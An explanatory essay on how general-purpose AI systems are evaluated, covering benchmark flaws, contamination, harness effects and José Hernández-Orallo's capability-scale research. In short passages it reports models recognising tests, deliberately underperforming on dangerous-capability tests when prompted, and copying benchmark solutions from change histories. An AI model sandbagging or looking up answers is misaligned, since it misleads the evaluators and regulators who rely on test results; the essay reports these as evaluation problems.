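# Evaluating general-purpose AI systems, and José Hernández-Orallo's work on measuring capabilities

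## Background: general-purpose AI, benchmarks and José Hernández-Orallo

AI evaluation is the field of research that measures what AI systems can do and how they behave. For a long time most of these systems did one job each, and a test of that job was enough. But large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, can write a reply to almost any request, so people now use the same system for contracts, computer programs, medical questions and school essays. Researchers still judge such systems mostly by their average scores on fixed sets of questions. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, has worked since the 1990s on a different approach, which is to establish how demanding tasks are and then measure how demanding a task a given system can handle.

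### Specialised and general-purpose systems

People can use a general-purpose AI system for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. European law has its own definition of general-purpose AI, with legal duties attached. The report also distinguishes the model, which is the trained program at the core, from the system, which is the model together with whatever the developer puts around it. For example, ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to a model such as GPT-5. Test results apply to the specific configuration tested, and switching a tool on or off can change them a good deal.

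Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text and other data, then refine it with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Nobody writes a routine for adding numbers or drafting letters. The model learns such abilities from data, so its developers have to test it afterwards to find out what it can do.

A specialised system can be tested on tasks much like those it will be used for. Suppose a nature reserve wants software to name the animal in each picture from its camera traps. The staff can set aside 2,000 pictures from those cameras, have a zoologist label them and count how many the software gets right. If it gets 95% right, the reserve has a fair estimate of how often the software will be right next month, with a standard error of about half a percentage point (for a proportion p over n independent items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 −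 p)/n). The estimate holds because the test pictures and the future pictures come from the same source. New cameras or a newly arrived species would make it less reliable, but the staff know to watch for such changes.

Nobody can set aside a sample like that for a general-purpose system, because users will think up many of its tasks only after its release, and the mix differs from one user to the next. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, Hernández-Orallo and Steffen discuss the problem using addition. If somebody claims to be able to add, Hernández-Orallo wants to know up to how many digits, since some sums are too long for anyone to finish. An average result on a fixed mix of sums means little to him, because he does not know whether tomorrow's sums will have three digits or ten. He would rather order the sums by difficulty and arrive at a statement such as "five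 digits in ten seconds", which can still be used to make forecasts when the mix changes.

### From items to a score

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so that anyone can compare the results of different systems. Each question or problem is called an item (many papers say "instance"). Several steps lead from the items to the published score, and a test of addition is simple enough to show them all. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested how well leading models add two whole numbers, using the following steps.

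1. They made the items. For every length from 1 to 100 digits they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length, 10,000 sums in all.
2. They put each item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. It asked for A + B and told the model to write just the answer.
3. They extracted an answer from each response. A program deleted any commas and picked out the run of digits closest to the correct sum.
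4. They graded the answer: correct if it matched the sum exactly, incorrect otherwise.
5. They averaged the grades, and so obtained the share of correct answers at each length.

The score over n items is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to item i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers usually mean this score when they say "accuracy".

Each step involves a choice that others might have made differently. Under these grading rules, if the true sum is 1234, a response that gives 1234 and then settles on 9999 counts as correct, while "1 234", with a space, counts as wrong. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts and found none that raised accuracy significantly. In other benchmarks, the answer is a multiple-choice letter, a program that the graders run against a set of checks, or an essay that a human or another model judges.

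The score is the system's performance on those items, so it can change when the items change. For example, a system that adds numbers of up to 20 digits perfectly and always fails on longer ones would score 20% on the full set of 10,000 sums, but 100% if tested only on the sums of up to 20 digits.

### Olympiad gold and a wrong sum

Bengio and colleagues report that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems under competition-like conditions. The olympiad is a contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians, and its problems require proofs.

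Bie and colleagues tested addition on ordinary commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The olympiad medal results came from different but closely related systems, Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI.

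The mistakes also differed from human ones. GPT-5 did significantly better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, whereas a pupil would be unlikely to find a 60-digit sum easier than a 59-digit one. Bie and colleagues connect this with the software that prepares text for the model, which cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, with a shorter group at the end if the length does not divide evenly.

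Multiplication gives an even smaller example. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, went through all products of two whole numbers in order of size and told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer. The model got every product right when both factors were at most 126. For 127 × 82, it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

One could object that a language model should use a calculator, and this mostly works. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs made far fewer errors in the addition test, and the remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) likewise notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, though they still make mistakes. The wrong sums themselves are therefore probably only a minor practical problem. Bie and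 colleagues are worried because such weaknesses cannot be fully anticipated, and they doubt that fixing them one at a time, after someone finds them, will produce a reliable general-purpose system.

Newer models have gaps of this sort as well. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were, with tools switched off. Every model whose limit they could locate lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items and at 627 in the best case. Claude Fable 5, a leading model of 2026, kept an exact count up to 317, apart from a few slips. Reasoning at length before answering did not help on the whole, with a median change of zero across the 77 models tested both ways. A person with a pencil could keep counting past these limits. Dai and Fan note that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient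 for the long tasks people hope to give AI systems.

Human skills follow a rough order, so examiners don't need to check that someone who can prove olympiad theorems can also add. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because success on a hard task does not assure success on an easier one. A high score in competition mathematics is evidence of ability in competition mathematics, but evaluators have to investigate separately how well it predicts performance on other tasks.

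### What people want from an evaluation

Some people only need a ranking and don't much care why one system scores higher than another. Average scores are enough for a company choosing between two models, or a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one, as long as all the systems were tested on the same items under the same conditions.

Two models could have the same accuracy and need quite different repairs, so a developer who wants to explain failures needs the results item by item. Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong sums and found two common faults. Sometimes a model shifted one of the numbers by a few places before adding, and sometimes it made what they call a close carry error, carrying a one when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. Together these faults account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those of GPT-5 and 92.4%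 of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's errors were mostly in carrying, while the other two models mostly failed to line the numbers up.

Users want to know whether the system will get a particular task right, and a good explanation of past failures can help predict this. According to Bie and colleagues, close carry errors behave largely like independent events, each with some probability p, so a sum containing n close carries avoids them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.02, for example, a sum with ten close carries would have about an 82% chance of avoiding these errors, and a sum with none could not have them. Two sums of the same length can therefore get different forecasts, whereas the average accuracy at that length would give the same number for both.

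Hernández-Orallo ties trust to this kind of prediction. In his conversation with Steffen, he says that trusting a machine means having a good enough model of it to know where to expect a valid result and where not to. Someone who has just watched a chatbot turn a mathematical conjecture into a poem will not expect it to fail at adding five numbers. Hernández-Orallo thinks it is unfair to leave users to learn all of this themselves, and he and Steffen discuss separate programs that would warn when a system is likely to fail.

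Judging safety is harder still, because the assessor often has to establish that a system *cannot* do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A single success would show that it can, but even after a hundred failures, another prompt might have worked. Bengio and colleagues write that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, partly because results depend on the examples and prompts used. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. Some models have also learned to distinguish tests from real use. An assessor also has to ask what the system tends to do with its abilities, which tests of ability alone cannot settle.

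These aims place conflicting demands on an evaluation, and much confusion comes from using a number produced for one aim to serve another, most often when readers treat a system's rank as a forecast. Hernández-Orallo's work is mainly about explanation and prediction.

### José Hernández-Orallo

José Hernández-Orallo is Director of Research at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He is also a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and a member of its Valencian Research Institute for AI. He has degrees in computer science from Valencia and a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His publisher, on Cambridge Blog's *Jose Hernandez-Orallo* page, credits him with pioneering the use of algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by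 the length of computer programs, in tests for AI. In his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), he looks for a common way to evaluate people, other animals and machines. The book won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2018. It does not define intelligence, and he says it has more about what does not work than about solutions. Many of his tools come from psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities, and from research on animal cognition.

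Hernández-Orallo is also a member of the EU's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to Cambridge's Institute of Technology and Humanity, as are his colleagues Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lorenzo Pacchiardi. The European Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members will advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities for two years on general-purpose models, including how to classify and evaluate them. Hernández-Orallo also reviewed parts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so its agreement with him on some points is not entirely independent. He does most of his research with others, and his regular co-authors include Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Cèsar Ferri, Wout Schellaert, Lexin Zhou, Lucy Cheke, John Burden, Ryan Burnell and Bao Sheng Loe.

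The main steps of the work, most of which Hernández-Orallo lists on his own web page, are these:

- 1998: intelligence tests derived from algorithmic information theory, with proposals for universal tests to follow
- 2017: *The Measure of All Minds*
- 2019: item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, applied to machine learning systems
- 2021: a measure of generality for natural and artificial intelligence
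- 2022: methods for evaluating capabilities from the features of individual items
- 2023: an article in *Science* on how researchers should report evaluation results
- 2024: an article in *Nature* on the reliability of larger language models
- April 2026: general scales for what tasks demand and what systems can do, in *Nature*
- 2026: measures of propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way

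## Performance: what a benchmark score says and what it leaves out

The case against reading a benchmark score as a forecast is short:

1. The score depends on the system and on the mix of items in the benchmark.
2. The people who built the benchmark chose that mix without knowing what a particular user would later ask, so the mix is arbitrary relative to future use.
3. Therefore the score alone does not tell a user how likely the system is to succeed on a new item.

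John Burden, a Cambridge colleague of Hernández-Orallo, provides notation for this in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024). Burden writes ψ(π, μ) for the average result of a system π on an item μ, and p for the distribution from which the testers draw their items. The expected score is Σ p(μ) ψ(π, μ), which multiplies the system's average result on each item by how often that item comes up, then adds the products. Only ψ depends on the system, since the testers choose p, and a reader who sees only the sum cannot recover either.

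An invented example shows how much p can matter. System A correctly answers 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, and system B correctly answers 70% and 40%. Both take two tests of 100 items each.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Test with 80 easy, 20 hard | Test with 20 easy, 80 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 34% |
| System B | 70% | 40% | 64% | 46% |

System A's score drops from 76% to 34% although the system hasn't changed. The ranking also flips, because A is better on easy items and B on hard ones. Someone with a hard item couldn't tell from either score that A has a 20% chance of solving it.

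The reserve with the camera traps could use its average as a forecast because it also knew where its future pictures would come from. Even that average is a poor forecast for any one picture. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this point in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, co-written by Hernández-Orallo. Their example is the language model DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest. If the model is given one very easy AIME problem and one very hard one, the average does not help anyone predict which it will get right. Zhou and colleagues add that the average is a poor predictor of performance even on other mathematics benchmarks.

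Burden thinks testers can't build a benchmark broad enough to cover everything, because the number of items needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. If tasks vary in three respects with ten settings each, there are 1,000 combinations to try, and with six respects there are a million. Users of a general-purpose system also combine tasks freely (his example is solving an equation through Latin poetry).

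All this would be true even of a flawless benchmark. Real benchmarks also have flaws, which matter because laboratories and governments base decisions on the scores.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems get nearly everything right. A system that could solve far harder problems then scores about the same as one that can barely solve these.

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The best score on Tier 4, the research-level part, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took a corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's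 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and describes it as the test's upper limit.

Tier 4 had 50 problems at first and has 43 now, so 5% meant two or three correct answers and 97.6% means roughly all but one. Scores near either end therefore depend on a few problems. A system that scores near zero may have almost solved the problems or been nowhere close, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Nor does a score near 100% show whether a system could solve much harder problems. The 92-point gain is also hard to interpret. If many of the problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement can let a system solve most of them at once, so the gain doesn't correspond to any particular increase in capability.

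When systems score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one, on which scores start low again. The new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones because the mix of items is different.

### Defective items

Some benchmark items are broken because they fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. OpenAI supports the project. In June Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 it repaired 12 and deleted 7.

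The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems, but the repairs explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 62% by solving the other 31. Such faults can easily matter when scores are close, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a single mistake in the grading program had left five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 without credit for one correct answer each, worth about two points.

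Software benchmarks have had more trouble. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model must change the code of open-source projects to fix bugs described in real reports. A program runs a set of tests that the model never sees, and the change must pass all of them to count as a success. In 2024, OpenAI had experts screen the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in model announcements. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

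For this audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't specify. One test, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality the description didn't mention. The tests for one problem cover three bugs in a mathematics library, but the description covers only one of them.

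These percentages come from problems that a model had trouble with, so they can't be extended to all 500. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If a system could not pass any of those fairly, the highest score it could fairly reach would be around 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the slowdown may be due more to the tests than to the models. An audit of failures alone also misses bad code that passes the tests.

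OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some faults, such as overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, could make a correct repair fail, but the engineers also found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits count somewhat different things, but both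 estimates are much larger than the few points that often separate leading models.

### The software around the model

A language model needs a harness to play a game or repair a program. The harness is the software that shows the model the current situation, stores what it has written and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly change the model's score.

A striking case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a system has to figure out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chose to write down. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request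 to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

Memory mattered more here than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning effort set to none still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings retained the model's reasoning and condensed conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

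Both of Astra's scores are correct. The 62.7% is comparable with the scores of other models tested in the same way, and the 99.9% is closer to what people would get on these games if their own software preserved the model's reasoning. Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, but a widely repeated comparison used the 99.9% instead. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

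### Contamination and looking up the answer

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a system's training data. The system may then recall answers it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new items of the same kind.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an early example. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming puzzles from the contest site Codeforces. It regularly solved puzzles rated easy if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none that had appeared later. The comparison is persuasive because both sets of puzzles had the same difficulty rating.

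The audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of memorization in models from three companies. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, adapting its approach, to test what they could reproduce about each problem. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and of the official repair word for word. This proves that Gemini had been exposed to the problem, but not how much the exposure raised its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better clue to the effect of exposure. One of them required a parameter name that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the name and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

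Systems with access to files or the internet can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the fix. Cursor makes a coding tool and a model that competes with Claude. After Cursor sealed the histories and restricted internet access, Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

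The drop is smaller than the 63% might suggest. If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. Apparently it could solve most of them anyway, and looked up the answers because that was quicker. This is a reason not to treat every contaminated success as fake, though the score doesn't show which problems the model could have solved without looking them up.

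Scores can be too low for a similar reason. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so without doing worse on harmless tests. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could exploit this.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

One way to keep a benchmark from saturating is to discard questions that current models can answer. This is adversarial item selection, and its best-known product is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of question writers built the exam and describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only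 if the models failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. After two rounds of expert review, and with some questions held out as a private set, 2,500 remained for the public set.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the resulting set of questions, and o1 scored 8.0%. The article describes such low scores as "partially by design". For example, suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 school questions and 50 of 1,000 research questions. If the testers keep only the questions it got wrong, 50 school questions and 950 research questions remain, and the model scores close to zero on both sets. Those scores reflect the filter, so the testers need another way to establish whether the questions are hard, such as having experts examine them.

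The filter also has side effects. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may fail it during the check. The question then stays in, and the same model will later answer it correctly on about half its attempts, so its score rises above zero without any improvement. The builders therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A question with a wrong answer in the key is also very likely to survive, because good models' correct answers will be marked wrong, so removing it depends on the reviewers noticing the error. Finally, the models used as filters are at a disadvantage compared with later models, because the builders removed the questions the filtering models could answer.

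The questions still have value. GPT-5, which came out after they were public, reached 25.3%, and the builders keep a private set to check whether such gains come from exposure to the public questions. They claim only that a high score would mean expert-level performance on closed academic questions with checkable answers, 41% of which are in mathematics. They write that it would not by itself suggest that a system can do research on its own.

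### Bundled steps and answer options

Humanity's Last Exam also advised contributors that they could change a question when a model chose the right answer for bad reasons, for instance by altering the number of answer options. Adding options makes the right answer harder to guess, but answering properly takes no more knowledge. Zhou and colleagues use the term "funnelling" for the effect of answer options on difficulty.

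Suppose a system can answer a share s of the items without guessing and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is s + (1 − s)/k. If s is 40%, the system would score 40% on open questions, 55% with four options and 70% with two. Testers can correct for guessing by computing (score − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which gives 40% again in both cases, but only if the guesses are random. Usually they aren't quite random, since a system may rule out some obviously wrong options, or choose a plausible wrong one that it would never have produced on an open question.

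Bundling several questions into one, by contrast, lowers scores. Zhou and colleagues imagine an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. A system that has a 95% chance of getting each sum right, independently of the others, has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting all ten right. The exercise is harder than a single sum but doesn't require a better grasp of quantities. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and regard it as a common trick for making benchmarks look more demanding. A reader who took the 60% as a measure of skill at addition would underestimate the system.

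Real work often consists of many easy steps, and a bookkeeper who needs all ten sums right should use the 60% figure. But someone who needs only one sum should expect 95%. An evaluator can serve both only if the test results separate the length of an exercise from the difficulty of its steps.

### Construct validity

A test with sound items, fresh questions and a fixed harness may still measure something other than the property it is named after. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the intended property its construct validity. Eriksson and colleagues retell a medical example in which a model identified collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Researchers then noticed that many of the positive images showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had learned to detect the tube, and its performance fell by more than 20% when the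 researchers removed those images. It would have been weakest on patients who had not yet been treated, the ones doctors want such a model for.

The broadest survey of language model benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They searched 46,114 conference papers and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts then reviewed these papers using a questionnaire. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of these definitions concerned something contested, like "harmlessness". About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their test was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where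 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Bean and colleagues give examples of how what a benchmark tests can differ from its label. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and scores on a benchmark that reuses them will not predict how well a model handles large numbers. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but say that contamination has probably raised its scores over time and that its creators did not analyse the models' errors. They also ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". Zhou and colleagues rated what common benchmarks require and found the same kind of mismatch. Many tests missed part of the range they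 were supposed to cover or also required other abilities.

Eriksson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They reviewed about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and sorted the problems into nine groups, including commercial incentives and cultural bias. Because they deliberately chose papers that focus on criticism, their review shows what can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often it does. They are right about the stakes, though. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, so flaws in the benchmarks also weaken the law. In his essay, Burden worries most about safety, because a flawed test can lead developers to believe that a dangerous tendency is absent. He wants evaluators to aim for prediction and to measure capabilities.

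### What scores are good for

Burden also concedes that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50%. Automated tests take little time or money, so developers can run them repeatedly while training a model. Measuring capabilities takes more work because the evaluator has to understand what each test item requires.

Rankings can also stay much the same when defects make the scores wrong. When Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key lowers every model's score by roughly the same amount. Contamination is more likely to distort a ranking, because it may help one model and not another. So is a change in the mix of items when each model is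 better at a different kind, as with systems A and B. Small gaps need error bars. On 500 independent items, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

A stronger defence is that scores on different benchmarks correlate. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, then a score must carry some information beyond the test's own items, and combining many imperfect tests should cancel out some of their separate faults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns, who co-wrote *Measuring what Matters*, examines what the scores have in common. When standard statistical methods are applied to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores, they extract one dominant factor, which appears to be mostly a stand-in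 for model size. Similarly, children in a primary school who have bigger feet read better because they are older, but foot size doesn't help to predict which of two children of the same age reads better.

Kearns then built a model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method based on size trends. This supports the defenders' view that old scores, analysed the right way, can help predict results on new tests. But such a method forecasts another average, and a user with a single contract or sum to check still needs to know how demanding that item is.

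## What a robust evaluation has to establish

The failures of benchmark scores suggest six requirements for a better method, each with a check that anyone can run on a proposed method.

1. It explains failures in terms people understand. Give the explanation to someone who hasn't seen the results, and ask for one item the system will fail and a similar one it will pass. "It forgets to carry when a column adds up to 10" is enough to write both items, while "it scores 76%" is no help.
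2. It predicts success on single new items. The evaluator states a probability for each item before the system attempts it. These forecasts have to beat those of someone who always gives the system's average.
3. Its result survives a change of item mix. Compute the result once from a mostly easy set of items and once from a mostly hard one. The two should agree, apart from sampling error.
4. It does not depend on which other systems took the test. Remove half of them, repeat the analysis and see whether the result for the remaining systems moves.
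5. Its scale does not run out. Write an item that no current system can solve. The item should have a place on the scale, and adding it should leave the existing values alone.
6. It holds in actual use. Compare the forecasts with what happens when people use the system for their own work.

The only requirement an accuracy score easily meets is that it not depend on other systems. A system that gets 76% on a fixed test gets 76% whoever else takes it. But the score does depend on other systems if the test's builders picked items because certain models failed them, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Ranks and percentiles always depend on other systems, and so does any measure of difficulty based on how many systems fail an item.

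Like the mix of easy and hard items, the mix of subjects can distort a score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry in MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions. A simple average can therefore favour a model that is better at law even if it is much worse at chemistry, although nobody has a reason to think that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

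Some researchers test predictions of how AI systems will behave. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a forecaster sees a model's results on some evaluations and predicts its behaviour on others. A judge then grades the prediction. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a contest, planned for the NeurIPS conference, in which programs estimate the chance that a given system will succeed on a given item, without running the system. The items come from benchmarks kept private for the contest, so a program can't do well just by learning the average scores on familiar benchmarks.

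### Where the requirements conflict

The program that best predicts whether an AI system will succeed may not explain why it succeeds or fails. Such a program can use any clue that works, such as GPT-5's better results on sums whose length is a multiple of three. The blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes that people who build predictive models will add many features without being sure how they could meaningfully contribute. An explanation based on a few capabilities leaves out most of these clues, so it may predict less accurately.

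But an explanation is useful when conditions change. If OpenAI changed how its software splits long numbers, a program trained on the old results would keep favouring lengths divisible by three, while someone who knew the cause would realise that the pattern might no longer hold. To measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on the explanation, an evaluator can give both forecasters the same new items and compare their errors. The explanation is probably worth having if the gap is small, but a large gap means it is missing something that matters.

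Testing a system on a broad range of tasks is expensive. Estimating a success rate to within about ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 100 items, so testing even 1,000 combinations of task features separately would take 100,000. Evaluators need far fewer if they assume that success depends on task features in some regular way, because they can then use results on one combination to help predict results on similar ones. That assumption is risky for language models, whose abilities are uneven, so evaluators have to test it on combinations they didn't use to make their predictions.

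### Six paradigms

Researchers have mostly pursued these aims in separate communities. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), Burden, Tešić and two colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, sorted more than 125 papers by their goals, methods and research cultures, and found six main approaches.

| Paradigm | Goal | Usual method | What it misses | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems | The same items for every system, summarised as an average | Results apply to one item mix; contamination | 72 |
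| Evals | Find out whether a system is safe | People or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour ("red-teaming") | Finding no flaw does not prove there is none | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | Understand what lies behind performance | Designed tasks and a mathematical model linking capabilities to results | Hard to build; relies on theories of human psychology | 15 |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system works | A few tasks designed to rule out other explanations | Narrow findings that are hard to combine | 18 |
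| Real-world impact | Measure what a system changes for its users | Trials, often of people with and without AI help | Slow and difficult to organise | 4 |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | Guarantee a level of performance | Formal specifications and worst cases | Requires an understanding of the system that is often lacking | 10 |

A few papers count towards more than one paradigm. Burden and colleagues chose the papers for variety, with an emphasis on the last five years, so the numbers describe their collection better than they describe the field. They admit that benchmarking may be overrepresented.

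People in these communities use the same words for different things. Regulators who ask for a "capability evaluation" usually want to know whether a system is safe to release, while companies want to know whether it can take over certain tasks. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

Burden and colleagues also distinguish ways of summarising results. Benchmarkers usually report an average, and people who run evals often look for the worst case. Construct-oriented researchers more often report a function that gives the expected result for each kind of input, such as the chance of success at each level of difficulty. Readers can apply this function to a new item or a new mix of items, which they can't do with an average. Burden and colleagues therefore argue that construct-oriented results can withstand changes in the test set and transfer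 more readily to real use. They work on such methods themselves and offer no head-to-head comparison, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

No single paradigm meets all six requirements. Real-world trials come closest to actual use, but a model may be replaced before its trial finishes. Burden and colleagues recommend combining paradigms. Developers already combine benchmarks with evals, but other combinations are uncommon.

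### Publishing results item by item

The easiest reform is to publish whether the system got each item right, along with the average score. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued for this in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023). In the subtitle, as Hernández-Orallo lists it, they blame "aggregate metrics and lack of access to results" for limiting understanding. With the individual results, a reader can recompute the score for a different mix of items, look for patterns in the failures and find suspicious items that every good model gets "wrong".

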